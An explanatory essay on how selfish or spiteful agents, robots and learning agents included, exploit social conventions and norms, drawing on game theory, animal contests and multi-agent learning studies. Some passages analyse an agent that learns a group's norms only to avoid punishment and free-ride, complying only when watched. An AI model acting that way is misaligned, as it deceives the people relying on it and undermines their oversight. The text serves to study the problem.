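# How self-interested and antisocial agents use social conventions and norms

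## What are social knowledge, self-interest and spite?

Conventions and social norms are the mostly unwritten rules that members of a group use to coordinate their behaviour. They govern, for example, which side of a path to walk on, whether to return a favour and how to share a cake. Someone who knows a group's rules can predict much of what its members will do, what they will expect of a newcomer and what they are likely to punish. The same holds for groups of robots or computer programs, and researchers use the word "agent" for anything, human or artificial, that chooses among actions. Being able to predict others helps agents to cooperate, but it can also help an agent that has no wish to cooperate.

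*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a warehouse shared by robots from several designers. The first designer sets rules for all the robots, including traffic rules and a rule that a robot must return each tool to its storage place after using it. This works well until a new designer, under pressure from his bosses for better results, builds a robot that does whatever is best for its own output. The new robot drops each tool where it finished the job. This saves it the return trip, but other robots fail at their tasks because the tools are missing. The new robot still finds most of the tools it needs on the shelves because the others keep putting them back.

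The new robot benefits from social knowledge, which here means knowledge of a group's conventions, norms, reputations and sanctions (the penalties that members impose on rule-breakers). An agent can have this knowledge whether or not it shares the group's aims. How far can agents that care only for themselves, or that want others to lose, use it for their own ends? And what should the designer of the warehouse do about it?

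### Two games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic tool is the payoff matrix, a table of what each player gets from each combination of choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people, A and B, want to meet for dinner at either of two restaurants and do not care which. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

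| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. This game has two obvious ones: both players go to Luigi's, or both go to Fabio's. A coordination game is a game with at least two such equilibria, where the players share an interest in reaching one of them. Their interests need not match perfectly. When a phone call drops, each person would rather the other called back and paid, but both would rather pay than not talk.

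The prisoner's dilemma is less friendly. Each player either cooperates or defects:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, A does better by defecting. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the dilemma depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. From best to worst, they are defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the other defects.

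In a repeated game, the same players meet more than once, so they can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. Two academics who swap houses every summer face a prisoner's dilemma each year, since leaving the other's house in a mess is easier than cleaning it. Each can adopt "tit-for-tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying what the other did last.

The discount factor, usually written δ, determines how much a player values future payoffs. It is a number between 0 and 1 by which the player multiplies a payoff for each round of waiting. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The factor can represent the player's impatience or the probability that there will be another round. A player with δ near zero gives almost no weight to later rounds.

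### Convention, social norm and social law

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls it arguably the received view. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how people act in some recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects the others to. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each wants everyone to conform if nearly everyone does. There is also another regularity that they would all have wanted to follow if nearly everyone else had. All this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

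Driving on the right fits Lewis's definition of a convention. Driving on the left would work as well, but each driver wants to use the same side as the others. Philosophers have since criticized almost every clause of the definition, and Lewis himself relaxed "everyone" to allow exceptions, but the core has survived: a convention solves a coordination problem, and each party wants to follow it if the others do.

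The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, reserves the term "social norm" for rules that govern "mixed-motive" situations, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. She counts a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on the condition that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that the others may punish or reward them. Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it, if people have stopped believing that others will.

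Cutting a cake into equal parts is an example. The person with the knife would like a bigger slice, but may take an equal one because that is what people do and what the others at the table think is right. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm more briefly as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. Queueing for coffee is a norm under this definition, but taking milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other.

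Authors disagree about whether sanctions are part of what defines a norm. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, write that Bicchieri distinguishes norms from conventions by the expectation of sanctions. This simplifies Bicchieri's own text, in which some people follow a norm simply because they find others' expectations reasonable, and a norm may go entirely unenforced. Malle and colleagues also leave sanctions out of their definition. It is safer to distinguish the two by the underlying game: following a convention serves a person's own interests, while following a norm often goes against them.

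The distinction can be unclear in practice. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, imagine pedestrians who keep to the right to avoid bumping into each other. Over time people come to think of this as the proper way to walk. Someone alone on the street in the middle of the night still keeps right, which coordination can no longer explain because there is nobody to bump into.

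A social law comes from a designer. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed that mobile robots on marked paths all keep to the right, which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller. Each programmer obeys the law and may assume that the rest do. More formally, in Tennenholtz (1998), *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, a social law strikes some actions off the list from which each agent may choose. (Tennenholtz calls the extreme case, a law that leaves each agent exactly one action, a "convention". This is a different thing from Lewis's convention, since it doesn't require that the agents want to conform.)

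Nothing in this definition gives an agent a reason to obey. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that agents are supposed to obey only because their designers built them to, and that one agent might do better by breaking the law while the rest keep it. Tennenholtz grants that some laws may be irrational to obey once every agent has its own designer. The proposed remedy was to look for "stable" laws, which an agent has no reason to break as long as the other obeys. But Tennenholtz also showed that some encounters have no stable law, at least for the agents in that model, which maximise their worst-case payoff. A designer can sometimes remove the choice to disobey, as in Mellema and colleagues' example of a school that puts up a barrier to stop parents from parking at its entrance.

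The warehouse has no barriers, and its two kinds of social law address different games. Keeping to the right is a coordination problem, and even the new robot has reason to do it, because a collision would delay it too. Returning tools looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, a robot saves time by dropping its tool, but if they all do this, they all waste time searching. So the same indifferent robot may keep to the right but fail to return its tools.

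### One formula for three kinds of agent

"Selfish" and "spiteful" are loose words in ordinary speech. One way to pin them down is to suppose that an agent tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

*own payoff − α × the other's payoff*

Payoffs here are the tangible results in the matrix, such as money or time. The number α is the spite weight. A self-interested agent has α = 0 and gives the other's payoff no weight. An antisocial or spiteful agent has a positive α and counts the other's losses as gains to itself. A prosocial agent has a negative α, so the formula adds a multiple of the other's payoff to its own. The table applies the formula to the prisoner's dilemma above, with weights of zero and one half.

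| Outcome | Payoffs (own, other's) | Self-interested, α = 0 | Spiteful, α = ½ | Prosocial, α = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the other defects | 0, 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Only this agent defects | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Switching from cooperation to defection raises the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, whatever the other does. The switch therefore changes the quantity by 1 + 3α, so the agent defects whenever α is above −⅓. This includes agents with a little goodwill, whose α is between −⅓ and 0. The self-interested agent and the spiteful one both defect, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from this game alone.

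Self-interested and spiteful agents behave differently when harm brings no profit. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of its own payoff to destroy 3 units of another's. The change in its utility is −1 + 3α, which is positive only when α is above ⅓. The self-interested agent never takes the offer, and the spiteful one in the table does. In the warehouse, the new robot leaves tools lying about because returning them takes time. If a conveyor belt returned them without taking any of the robot's time, it would have no reason to leave them there, whereas a sufficiently spiteful robot would still hide them. Brafman and Tennenholtz call any agent that does not conform to the social law "malicious", which is misleading because the agents they analyse only maximise their own payoffs. Their α is zero, and the damage they do is a by-product.

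The formula does not fit every motive. Bicchieri describes a pure altruist who wants only for the other person's desires to be satisfied, however much the altruist loses. No finite α describes such a person, because the formula always gives some weight to the agent's own payoff.

Bicchieri's norm follower is a more interesting exception. When the conditions for a norm of cooperation hold, this person ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then exploiting the other, and being exploited last. For people with this ranking, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which each wants to cooperate if the other does. No value of α produces this ranking from the payoffs above, because preferring mutual defection to exploiting the other requires an α below −3, while preferring to exploit rather than be exploited requires an α above −1. At least in this game, then, following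 a norm is not the same as putting a weight on the other person's welfare.

### Knowing, obeying and caring

Knowing a norm, obeying it, and caring about those it protects are different things, though people tend to confuse them. Malle and colleagues separate the first two. An agent knows a norm if it knows that enough of the community follow the norm's instruction and demand that others do the same. It complies if it also tries to follow the instruction for that reason. Normative competence, the ability to perceive a group's norms and reason about them, is a matter of knowing and implies nothing about what the agent will do with the knowledge.

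Bicchieri uses the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972, as an example of people who know a norm well and arrange never to have to act on it. Among the Ik, accepting help created a duty to repay it, and meeting someone on the way home from a hunt created a duty to share. In Turnbull's account, the starving Ik avoided these duties without breaking any rule by mending leaking roofs at night, before anyone could offer to help, and by hunting alone and in secret. Later researchers have disputed Turnbull's portrait, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence, but it does show that evading norms can require knowing them precisely.

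It is easy to build an agent that obeys a social rule without social knowledge, if "obeying" means only acting as the rule requires. Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law is for robots that share a grid but cannot sense one another. Every robot moves constantly along the same fixed, snaking route through every square. The robots never collide, although one may have to tour the whole grid to reach a neighbouring square. Such a robot has no knowledge that other robots exist or of what they expect of it, and nobody would say that it cares about them.

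An agent can also care about others without knowing their norms. Bicchieri points out that prohibitions such as not staring at passers-by are hard for foreigners to learn, because nobody can observe an action that people don't perform. A kind visitor may therefore offend people by staring at them. An agent that knows a norm and cares about others may still break it. For example, a warehouse robot might leave a drill out because it can see that its neighbour needs it next.

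On Bicchieri's account, some people follow a norm without caring about it. They divide a cake equally, for example, only because the others might punish them for an unequal split. This is strategic compliance, obeying a norm only because, and only as long as, doing so is in one's interest. When others are watching, it looks the same as fairness, so telling the two apart generally requires changing who is watching or the consequences of a violation. Bicchieri expects this motive to weaken when people act anonymously and nobody can punish them.

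## Why would an agent that cares for no one follow a convention?

A new warehouse robot keeps to the right to avoid collisions that would delay it. As long as the other robots keep right, this is its best reply, the choice that serves it best given what they are doing. In a Nash equilibrium everyone plays a best reply, so the pattern can hold without enforcement.

Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) explains how such a pattern keeps itself going. People who have seen others drive on the right expect them to do it again, which gives each driver a reason to drive on the right. Each driver who does so adds to the precedents. For example, in Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes, and residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. The habit lasted for about a decade, until the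 cut-offs ended. It needed no enforcement, because anyone who broke it only made their own call harder to finish.

Drivers hardly need the threat of a fine to keep right. Lewis answers the objection that they do it to avoid fines by saying that a driver who expected everyone else to be on the left would drive there too, regardless of the police.

The argument depends on how confident an agent is that others will conform. In the restaurant game, a player who thinks it more than 50% likely that the other will go to Luigi's should go there too. In a riskier game of Lewis's, doing one's part pays 3 if the other player does the same and −26 if not, while the alternative pays 0 or 1. A player then needs to be more than 90% sure that the other will do their part. Lewis also imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but who keeps whatever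 he receives if even one doesn't. Everyone would gain if they all paid, but Lewis would still keep his $10. Social knowledge is therefore part of a self-interested agent's reason to conform, because it needs to know how reliably others will.

Agents can settle on a convention without reasoning about each other. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, put 24 simulated agents in a world of berries of five colours. Each agent learned by trial and error and earned reward only from the berries it ate, 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster when more of them shared a colour, so all the agents gained from replanting the field in one colour. Although they had different favourites, they settled on shared colours, and some worked against their own favourite to do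 it. The agents could also temporarily knock each other out of the game, so the result doesn't show that conventions form without sanctions.

### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

Some situations have no single action that everyone should take. Suppose two drivers reach a crossroads at the same time, with these payoffs:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
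| **A waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium A goes and B waits, and in another B goes and A waits, but nothing in the game determines which one the drivers will play. If the drivers have no way to tell their positions apart, the only equilibrium left is for each to go with probability 1/11. Each then averages a payoff of 0, which is no better than waiting forever.

Now suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver at random and red to the other. A driver who sees red can expect the other to go, so waiting yields 0 and going yields −10. A driver who sees green can expect the other to wait, so going yields 1 and waiting yields 0. Both do best by obeying the light, and each averages ½. The light works because each driver knows what the other is likely to do, even though it can't force either of them to stop. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in their game theory course slides,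 *Correlated Equilibrium*, that such a light is fair as well as safe.

The general idea comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann. A random device selects a combination of actions and recommends to each player their part in it. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from a recommendation while the others follow theirs. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives an example in which it helps that players don't see each other's recommendations. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. The device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only A swerves, or only B swerves.

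If A's recommendation is to swerve, A knows that B is equally likely to swerve or to drive on. Swerving gives A an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and driving on gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so A swerves. If A's recommendation is to drive on, A knows that B will swerve, so A gets 7 by complying and would get 6 by swerving. Each player averages 5 this way, compared with 4⅔ in the equilibrium where they randomise independently.

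Aumann also proved that no physical device is necessary. If players start from the same prior beliefs, each maximises expected payoff given what they know, and all this is common knowledge, then their behaviour will form a correlated equilibrium. This holds even if no player has any goodwill, but the equilibrium may be a bad one.

An unreliable signal can still be worth following. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes a faulty traffic light, where a driver who sees green knows only that the other driver probably sees red. With the crossroads payoffs above, a self-interested driver who sees green should go only if the probability that the other will wait is above 10/11, or about 91%.

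### Owners and intruders

Biologists have applied the same reasoning to animals that fight over territory. In the hawk-dove game, two animals want a prize worth 2, and an injury is worth −4. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning or getting hurt, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter takes the prize. If both are ready to yield, each has an even chance of getting it without a fight.

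| | B fights | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) looked for evolutionarily stable strategies. Once a whole population has adopted such a strategy, a rare mutant with a different one can't spread. If the animals can't tell their roles apart, the stable strategy is to fight with a probability equal to the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, here ½. Against a population that does this, an animal gains 0.5 on average whether it fights or yields.

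Now suppose one animal always arrives first, and the population follows the rule "if owner, fight; if intruder, yield". Order of arrival then determines which animal yields, as the traffic light does. The owner gets 2 and the intruder 0, so an animal that is in each role half the time averages 1, twice as much as before. Neither animal gains by breaking the rule, because an intruder that fights gets −1 instead of 0, and an owner that yields gets 1 instead of 2.

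The argument does not depend on the owner being stronger or valuing the territory more. The reverse rule, under which owners give way to intruders, is just as stable in the model. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference between contestants is completely unrelated to strength or value, but argued that such a difference could still settle a contest.

The ownership rule holds only if the harm from fighting outweighs the value of the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with a version in which two fighters get ½ each, but with those numbers an intruder gains by fighting, and the rule collapses. The encyclopedia also reports an objection by the economist Robert Sugden that Lewis's definition excludes the ownership rule. An animal that follows the rule would rather its opponents always yielded, even when they are the owners, than followed the rule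 too.

The rule can also be stable without being good for everyone. An animal that was always the intruder would average 0, less than the 0.5 it would get if nobody recognised ownership, but it would do even worse by fighting an owner who fights back.

Owners usually win in nature, but the reason is disputed. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe a test on the speckled wood butterfly, whose males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females. The experimenter netted the owner of a patch and released it once another male had arrived. The new owner won every time, as the theory predicted. In later observations, however, an owner that had left for a while typically returned and retook the patch after a contest in the air. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a patch also persisted for longer in contests over it,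 which suggests they valued it more.

Holding a territory is valuable to a male butterfly. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that residents got about twice as many matings as non-residents. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019) found that when neither male had a clear claim to the territory, more active males were more likely to win, while age and body shape had little influence.

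Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners probably win mainly because they fight better or want the territory more. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) had already granted that territories are sometimes worth more to their owners, but he thought this usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest anyway. That is a fair defence of the model, but it can't show that ownership settles the contest in any particular species.

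Some evidence fits his view better. In *Do morphological and physiological characteristics of males of the dragonfly Macrothemis imitans* (2014), residents won every dispute, and the researchers found no link between being a resident and any bodily trait they measured. They caution that they may have removed residents too early in the day for such differences to show. The simple model also has trouble explaining why the reverse rule is rare, since it makes both rules equally stable. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* takes this to mean that the model leaves out important biology, such as uncertainty about who the owner is. So the ownership rule is mathematically sound, but it probably isn't the main reason most owners win.

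### How much spite can a convention survive?

All the agents so far have had a spite weight, α, of zero, but suppose α is positive. Two drivers get 1 each if they keep to matching sides of the road and −10 each if they clash. If the other driver keeps right, keeping right is worth 1 − α to the agent, and driving on the left is worth −10 + 10α. Keeping right is better whenever α is below 1. An agent with α = 0.9 gets little satisfaction from a safe journey, because the other driver has one too, but it still keeps right. It prefers the crash only when α is above 1, which means it would give up more than one unit of its own payoff to destroy one unit of the other's.

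The ownership rule is more fragile. An intruder that yields gets 0 while the owner gets 2, which is worth −2α to the intruder. If it fights, both get −1, which is worth −1 + α to the intruder. Fighting is better when −1 + α > −2α, or α > ⅓.

In both games, the threshold is what the agent loses by breaking the convention, divided by what the other loses. When a driver takes the wrong side, both drivers lose 11, so the threshold is 1. When an intruder fights, it loses 1 and the owner loses 3, so the threshold is 1/3.

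Conflict of interest lowers the threshold because it makes these two losses unequal. When interests coincide, both sides benefit equally from a convention, so neither can spoil it for the other without losing just as much. But if one side benefits much less, as may happen when interests conflict, it can hurt the other a lot while losing little itself.

A milder conflict has a threshold in between. Suppose A and B want to have dinner together, but A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's. If they meet, the one who prefers that restaurant gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they fail to meet, both get 0. If the convention is to go to Luigi's, B, who gains less from it, stops cooperating once α passes ½, while A keeps to it until α reaches 2.

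The ownership rule is more robust when fights do more harm. For a prize V and harm from injury C, an intruder fights only if its spite exceeds a threshold of (C − V)/(C + V). With a prize of 2, raising the harm from 4 to 20 raises the threshold from ⅓ to about 0.82, because a fight then hurts both sides so much that the prize hardly matters. As the harm falls towards the value of the prize, the threshold falls to zero, and the slightest spite is enough to start a fight.

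A spiteful owner has no reason to give way when the intruder yields, because fighting is then worth 2 and yielding only 1 − α. If both animals have an α above ⅓, each prefers to fight whatever the other does. They then get −1 each at every encounter, but would have averaged 1 under the ownership rule.

An agent can also conform while hoping that others won't. Lewis describes "nasty people" who dress like the majority at parties but would like a few badly dressed guests to sneer at. They reliably conform because they don't want to be sneered at themselves. Lewis declined to call this a convention, since the nasty guests don't want everyone to conform. The difference matters to a designer because such agents would have a reason to mislead newcomers about the dress code.

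### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed conventions for robots. One has the robots follow a slow, snaking route. Another is faster and is meant for robots that can sense others one square away.

This law lays a coarse grid of one-way lanes over the floor, with neighbouring lanes running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive at the same time, the one on a column goes first. Each robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the lanes for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block, it follows a set pattern that includes a long wait for other robots to finish.

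Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that robots under this law never collide. On a floor of n by n squares, with few robots relative to its size, a trip that would take t steps on an empty floor takes at most about t + 2n steps, ignoring smaller terms. A 100-step trip on a 100 by 100 floor would therefore take at most about 300 steps, while the snaking route could take up to 10,000.

The proofs assume that every programmer obeys, but self-interested robots would have their own reasons to follow much of this law. Arrival order decides who goes first at a junction, much as in the ownership rule. A robot that jumps the queue or drives the wrong way down a busy lane risks a collision that damages both robots. A robot in a hurry has less reason to obey the long wait, which exists partly to let the others finish. Designers can sometimes drop the wait. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that if the first step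 after a stop takes only 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step, each robot can still finish without the wait in about 1.5 times the time it would need alone.

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, built the agents' incentives into the search for rules. In their simulated traffic, two cars at a junction get 0 if both go. If only one goes, it gets 1 and the car that stops gets 0.7. The system gives different cars different rules, such as "give way to the left", "give way to the right" or no restriction, and rules with above-average payoffs spread. The resulting sets of rules prevent collisions, and no car gains by breaking them. These rules would also survive some spite. The car that gives way would lose 0.7 by going and reduce the other car's payoff by 1, so it obeys as long as α, the weight it puts on the other car's loss, is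 below 0.7.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also suggest another kind of law for their robots, such as requiring them to return shared tools or to tell other robots where to find a tool after using it. A self-interested robot would do better to disobey these laws, however many others obey, because obeying takes time from its own work to benefit others.

A shared signal doesn't help either. Aumann considers a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If a coin toss decided who defects and both players followed it, each would average 3, more than they get from mutual cooperation. But the player assigned to cooperate gets 0 by complying and 1 by defecting, so a self-interested player defects. Any other signal fails too, because defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Such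 a robot will return its tools only if something beyond the single encounter changes its payoffs, such as a sanction or a reputation that it wants to keep.

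## How can an agent learn a group's norms without sharing its aims?

A robot that wants to avoid punishment or protect its reputation has to know what the other robots count as misbehaviour. The warehouse's first designer could give it a list of rules, but most groups have no such list, so a newcomer has to work out the norms itself. It can do this without sharing the group's aims, by observing what members do and whom they punish or, if it learned from human writing, by drawing on what people have written about how to behave.

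### Inferring a norm from restraint

Suppose a new robot watches another one finish with a drill, drive past its next job and put the drill back on the shelf. The detour delays the other robot's work. A robot that cared only about its own output would rarely do this, so the detour is evidence of a norm.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose the newcomer initially gives a probability of 0.1 to the group having a norm of returning tools. It expects a robot to return a tool with probability 0.9 if the norm exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. Each return is nine times as likely with the norm as without it, so it multiplies the odds that the norm exists by nine.

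| Returns observed | Odds that the norm exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 81 to 1 | about 0.99 |

A robot that left its drill on the floor would divide the odds by nine again.

The newcomer learns this quickly only because returning a tool takes a robot out of its way. If the shelf were on the way to the next job, a robot might return its drill 80% of the time without any norm, and three returns would raise the probability that there is a norm only from 0.10 to about 0.14. The newcomer therefore needs a fair idea of what the others want, so that it can distinguish an agent following a norm from one doing what it would have done anyway.

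*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that learn this way. They live in a simulated orchard beside a river and eat apples for reward. The apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and one of three roles, such as cleaner or farmer. A learner considers 68 possible norms, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted.

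For each possible norm, the learner calculates the long-run value, *Q*, that every action would have for another agent that followed the norm while pursuing its own interests. It then assumes that the other agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*). Under this assumption, agents usually do what is best for them given the norm but sometimes slip, so a single violation doesn't rule the norm out. After each action it sees, the learner updates its belief in each norm separately, as in the drill example.

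To simplify the problem, the learner assumes that everyone shares the same norms, so it can combine evidence from all of them. It also assumes that the others know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to model their doubts.

In the main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents who practised five norms. It learned most of them within 300 time steps, while earlier methods based on trial and error had needed millions. It learned one norm badly, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, and ended up only 40% confident in it on average. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner often mistook a duty that was hard to fulfil for one that didn't exist.

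The learner also believed in many norms that nobody practised. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it was at least 95% sure of were real. Some of the false ones were near-copies of real norms, with a different pollution threshold. Others came from coincidences in what it saw. The cleaners never let the river become more than 55% polluted, so the learner never saw anyone move about when pollution was above that level and concluded that moving was then forbidden. A self-interested agent with these beliefs would pass up opportunities that nobody would mind it taking.

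What the agent does with its beliefs depends on a separate part of the model. It tries to maximise

*own reward − expected cost of breaking norms*

where the expected cost depends on how likely the agent thinks each norm is and on how much it minds breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set this second number high, so their learner obeyed the norms it had learned. But the number plays no part in how the learner interprets other agents' actions. If it were zero, the learner would form the same beliefs from the same observations and then do whatever paid best. They did not run this version, but it follows from their equations, and it would be an agent with normative competence and no inclination to obey.

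Such an agent depends on others that mind breaking norms. The simulation has no sanctions, so without such agents, none would show restraint and there would be nothing to infer. Norms can disappear even among agents that do mind. In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. A ban on overharvesting apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because all six agents visibly followed it. The group forgot its duties, such as cleaning the river, even when agents lived for 600 steps. These duties applied only to particular roles, so a novice often had just one other agent to learn from. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps whether to follow norms they were unsure of, so they abandoned some duties halfway through.

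### Learning from punishment

A newcomer can learn a norm from punishment even if it knows little about what the others want. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) designed an agent, the classifier norm model, that learns this way.

The agents can zap each other with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a temporary mark. If the target is zapped again before the mark fades, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps. Whenever one agent has another in range, zapping it counts as disapproval and not zapping it counts as approval. Every agent can learn from all of these events, including those between other agents.

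Each agent has two neural networks. The first is a classifier that takes a single image of what an agent saw just before it had the chance to zap, and estimates the probability that the agent zapped. It learns by comparing its estimates with the public record. The second network chooses the agent's own actions, using what the agent sees and remembers and the classifier's estimate. This network learns by trial and error from the game's rewards and from an additional reward for punishing as the group does. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when the classifier's estimate is 50% or more, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it is lower.

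Vinitsky and colleagues tested groups of these agents on two tasks. One is a version of Köster, McKee and colleagues' berry field, where planting a single colour speeds up growth. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. None of them prefers blue. In the other task, agents eat apples that grow only if the group cleans up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. In both tasks, the group has to agree on a goal, and each agent would rather eat than work. An agent takes on the colour of its latest work and usually turns grey when it eats, so the others can spot a free-rider.

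The groups did better on both tasks than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the losses from being punished. They zapped about as often as the ordinary learners in the berry field and more often in the cleaning task, so the improvement must have come from how they used the zaps. In the berry field, a group's classifiers tended to amplify whatever pattern of punishment arose by chance early on. If agents happened to plant blue berries and punish free-riders, the group could settle on blue, which none of them preferred.

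A newcomer can't learn a norm from sanctions if everyone already obeys it. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier after a certain point, because otherwise the group's early gains soon faded. They suggest that once agents stop misbehaving, the classifier may see no more examples of punishment and forget what the group disapproves of. Restraint is easiest to observe when everyone obeys the norm, so an agent that learned from both sanctions and restraint would be harder to mislead. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with the full record of sanctions.

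Vinitsky and colleagues assume that their agents are intrinsically motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of, and they build this motive in with a bonus for zapping. The experiment therefore doesn't show that self-interest alone is enough to produce norms. Ordinary learners without the bonus could still zap rivals to get at their berries, but they were worse at cooperating. The classifier doesn't depend on the bonus, so a self-interested newcomer could train one on the same public record, use it to avoid punishment and leave the punishing to others.

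### A pointless taboo

The agents in a 2022 experiment had no such motive. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues placed eight agents at a time in a field with plenty of berries. Each agent learned only to maximise its own points, and eating a berry earned it 4. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of later berries to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so the cause was hard to identify.

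The agents could zap each other at a cost of 20 points to themselves and 35 to the target. The experiment had three versions:

- With no rules, agents could eat any berry, and zapping always lost points.
- With one important rule, an agent that ate a pink berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, and zapping it earned 15 points instead of costing 20.
- With an added "silly" rule, the same happened to an agent that ate a certain harmless berry.

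The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with the important rule, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. The group also earned more in total, even though it lost a net 20 points each time an agent was justifiably punished.

More surprisingly, adding the silly rule helped. For a while midway through training, groups with both taboos earned more than groups with only the important one. The agents first learned to stop zapping the innocent, then became better at catching offenders, and only then learned to avoid the forbidden berries. The second taboo gave them more offenders to practise on. Catching an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so they also became more reliable at punishing those who ate the poison.

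Köster and colleagues checked this by putting agents one at a time in an empty room with a single berry or a single offender. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the offender more than agents trained without it. Among groups with only the important rule, more punishment early in training went with less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). Among groups with both rules, the correlation was only −0.39, which could easily be chance.

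Self-interested agents can learn to obey and enforce a norm. But the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded the agents for enforcing them. Without that reward, a self-interested agent has no reason to give up 20 points to hurt another, and the agents in the version with no rules soon mostly stopped zapping. A spiteful agent would zap others without the reward if its spite weight, α, were above 20/35, or about 0.57. But it would be willing to zap the innocent as well as the guilty, so a newcomer would learn little about the rules from its punishments.

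The result also suggests that an outsider may have trouble telling important norms from pointless ones, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that three novices with no established norms also converged on shared norms when they watched one another, many of which had no use.

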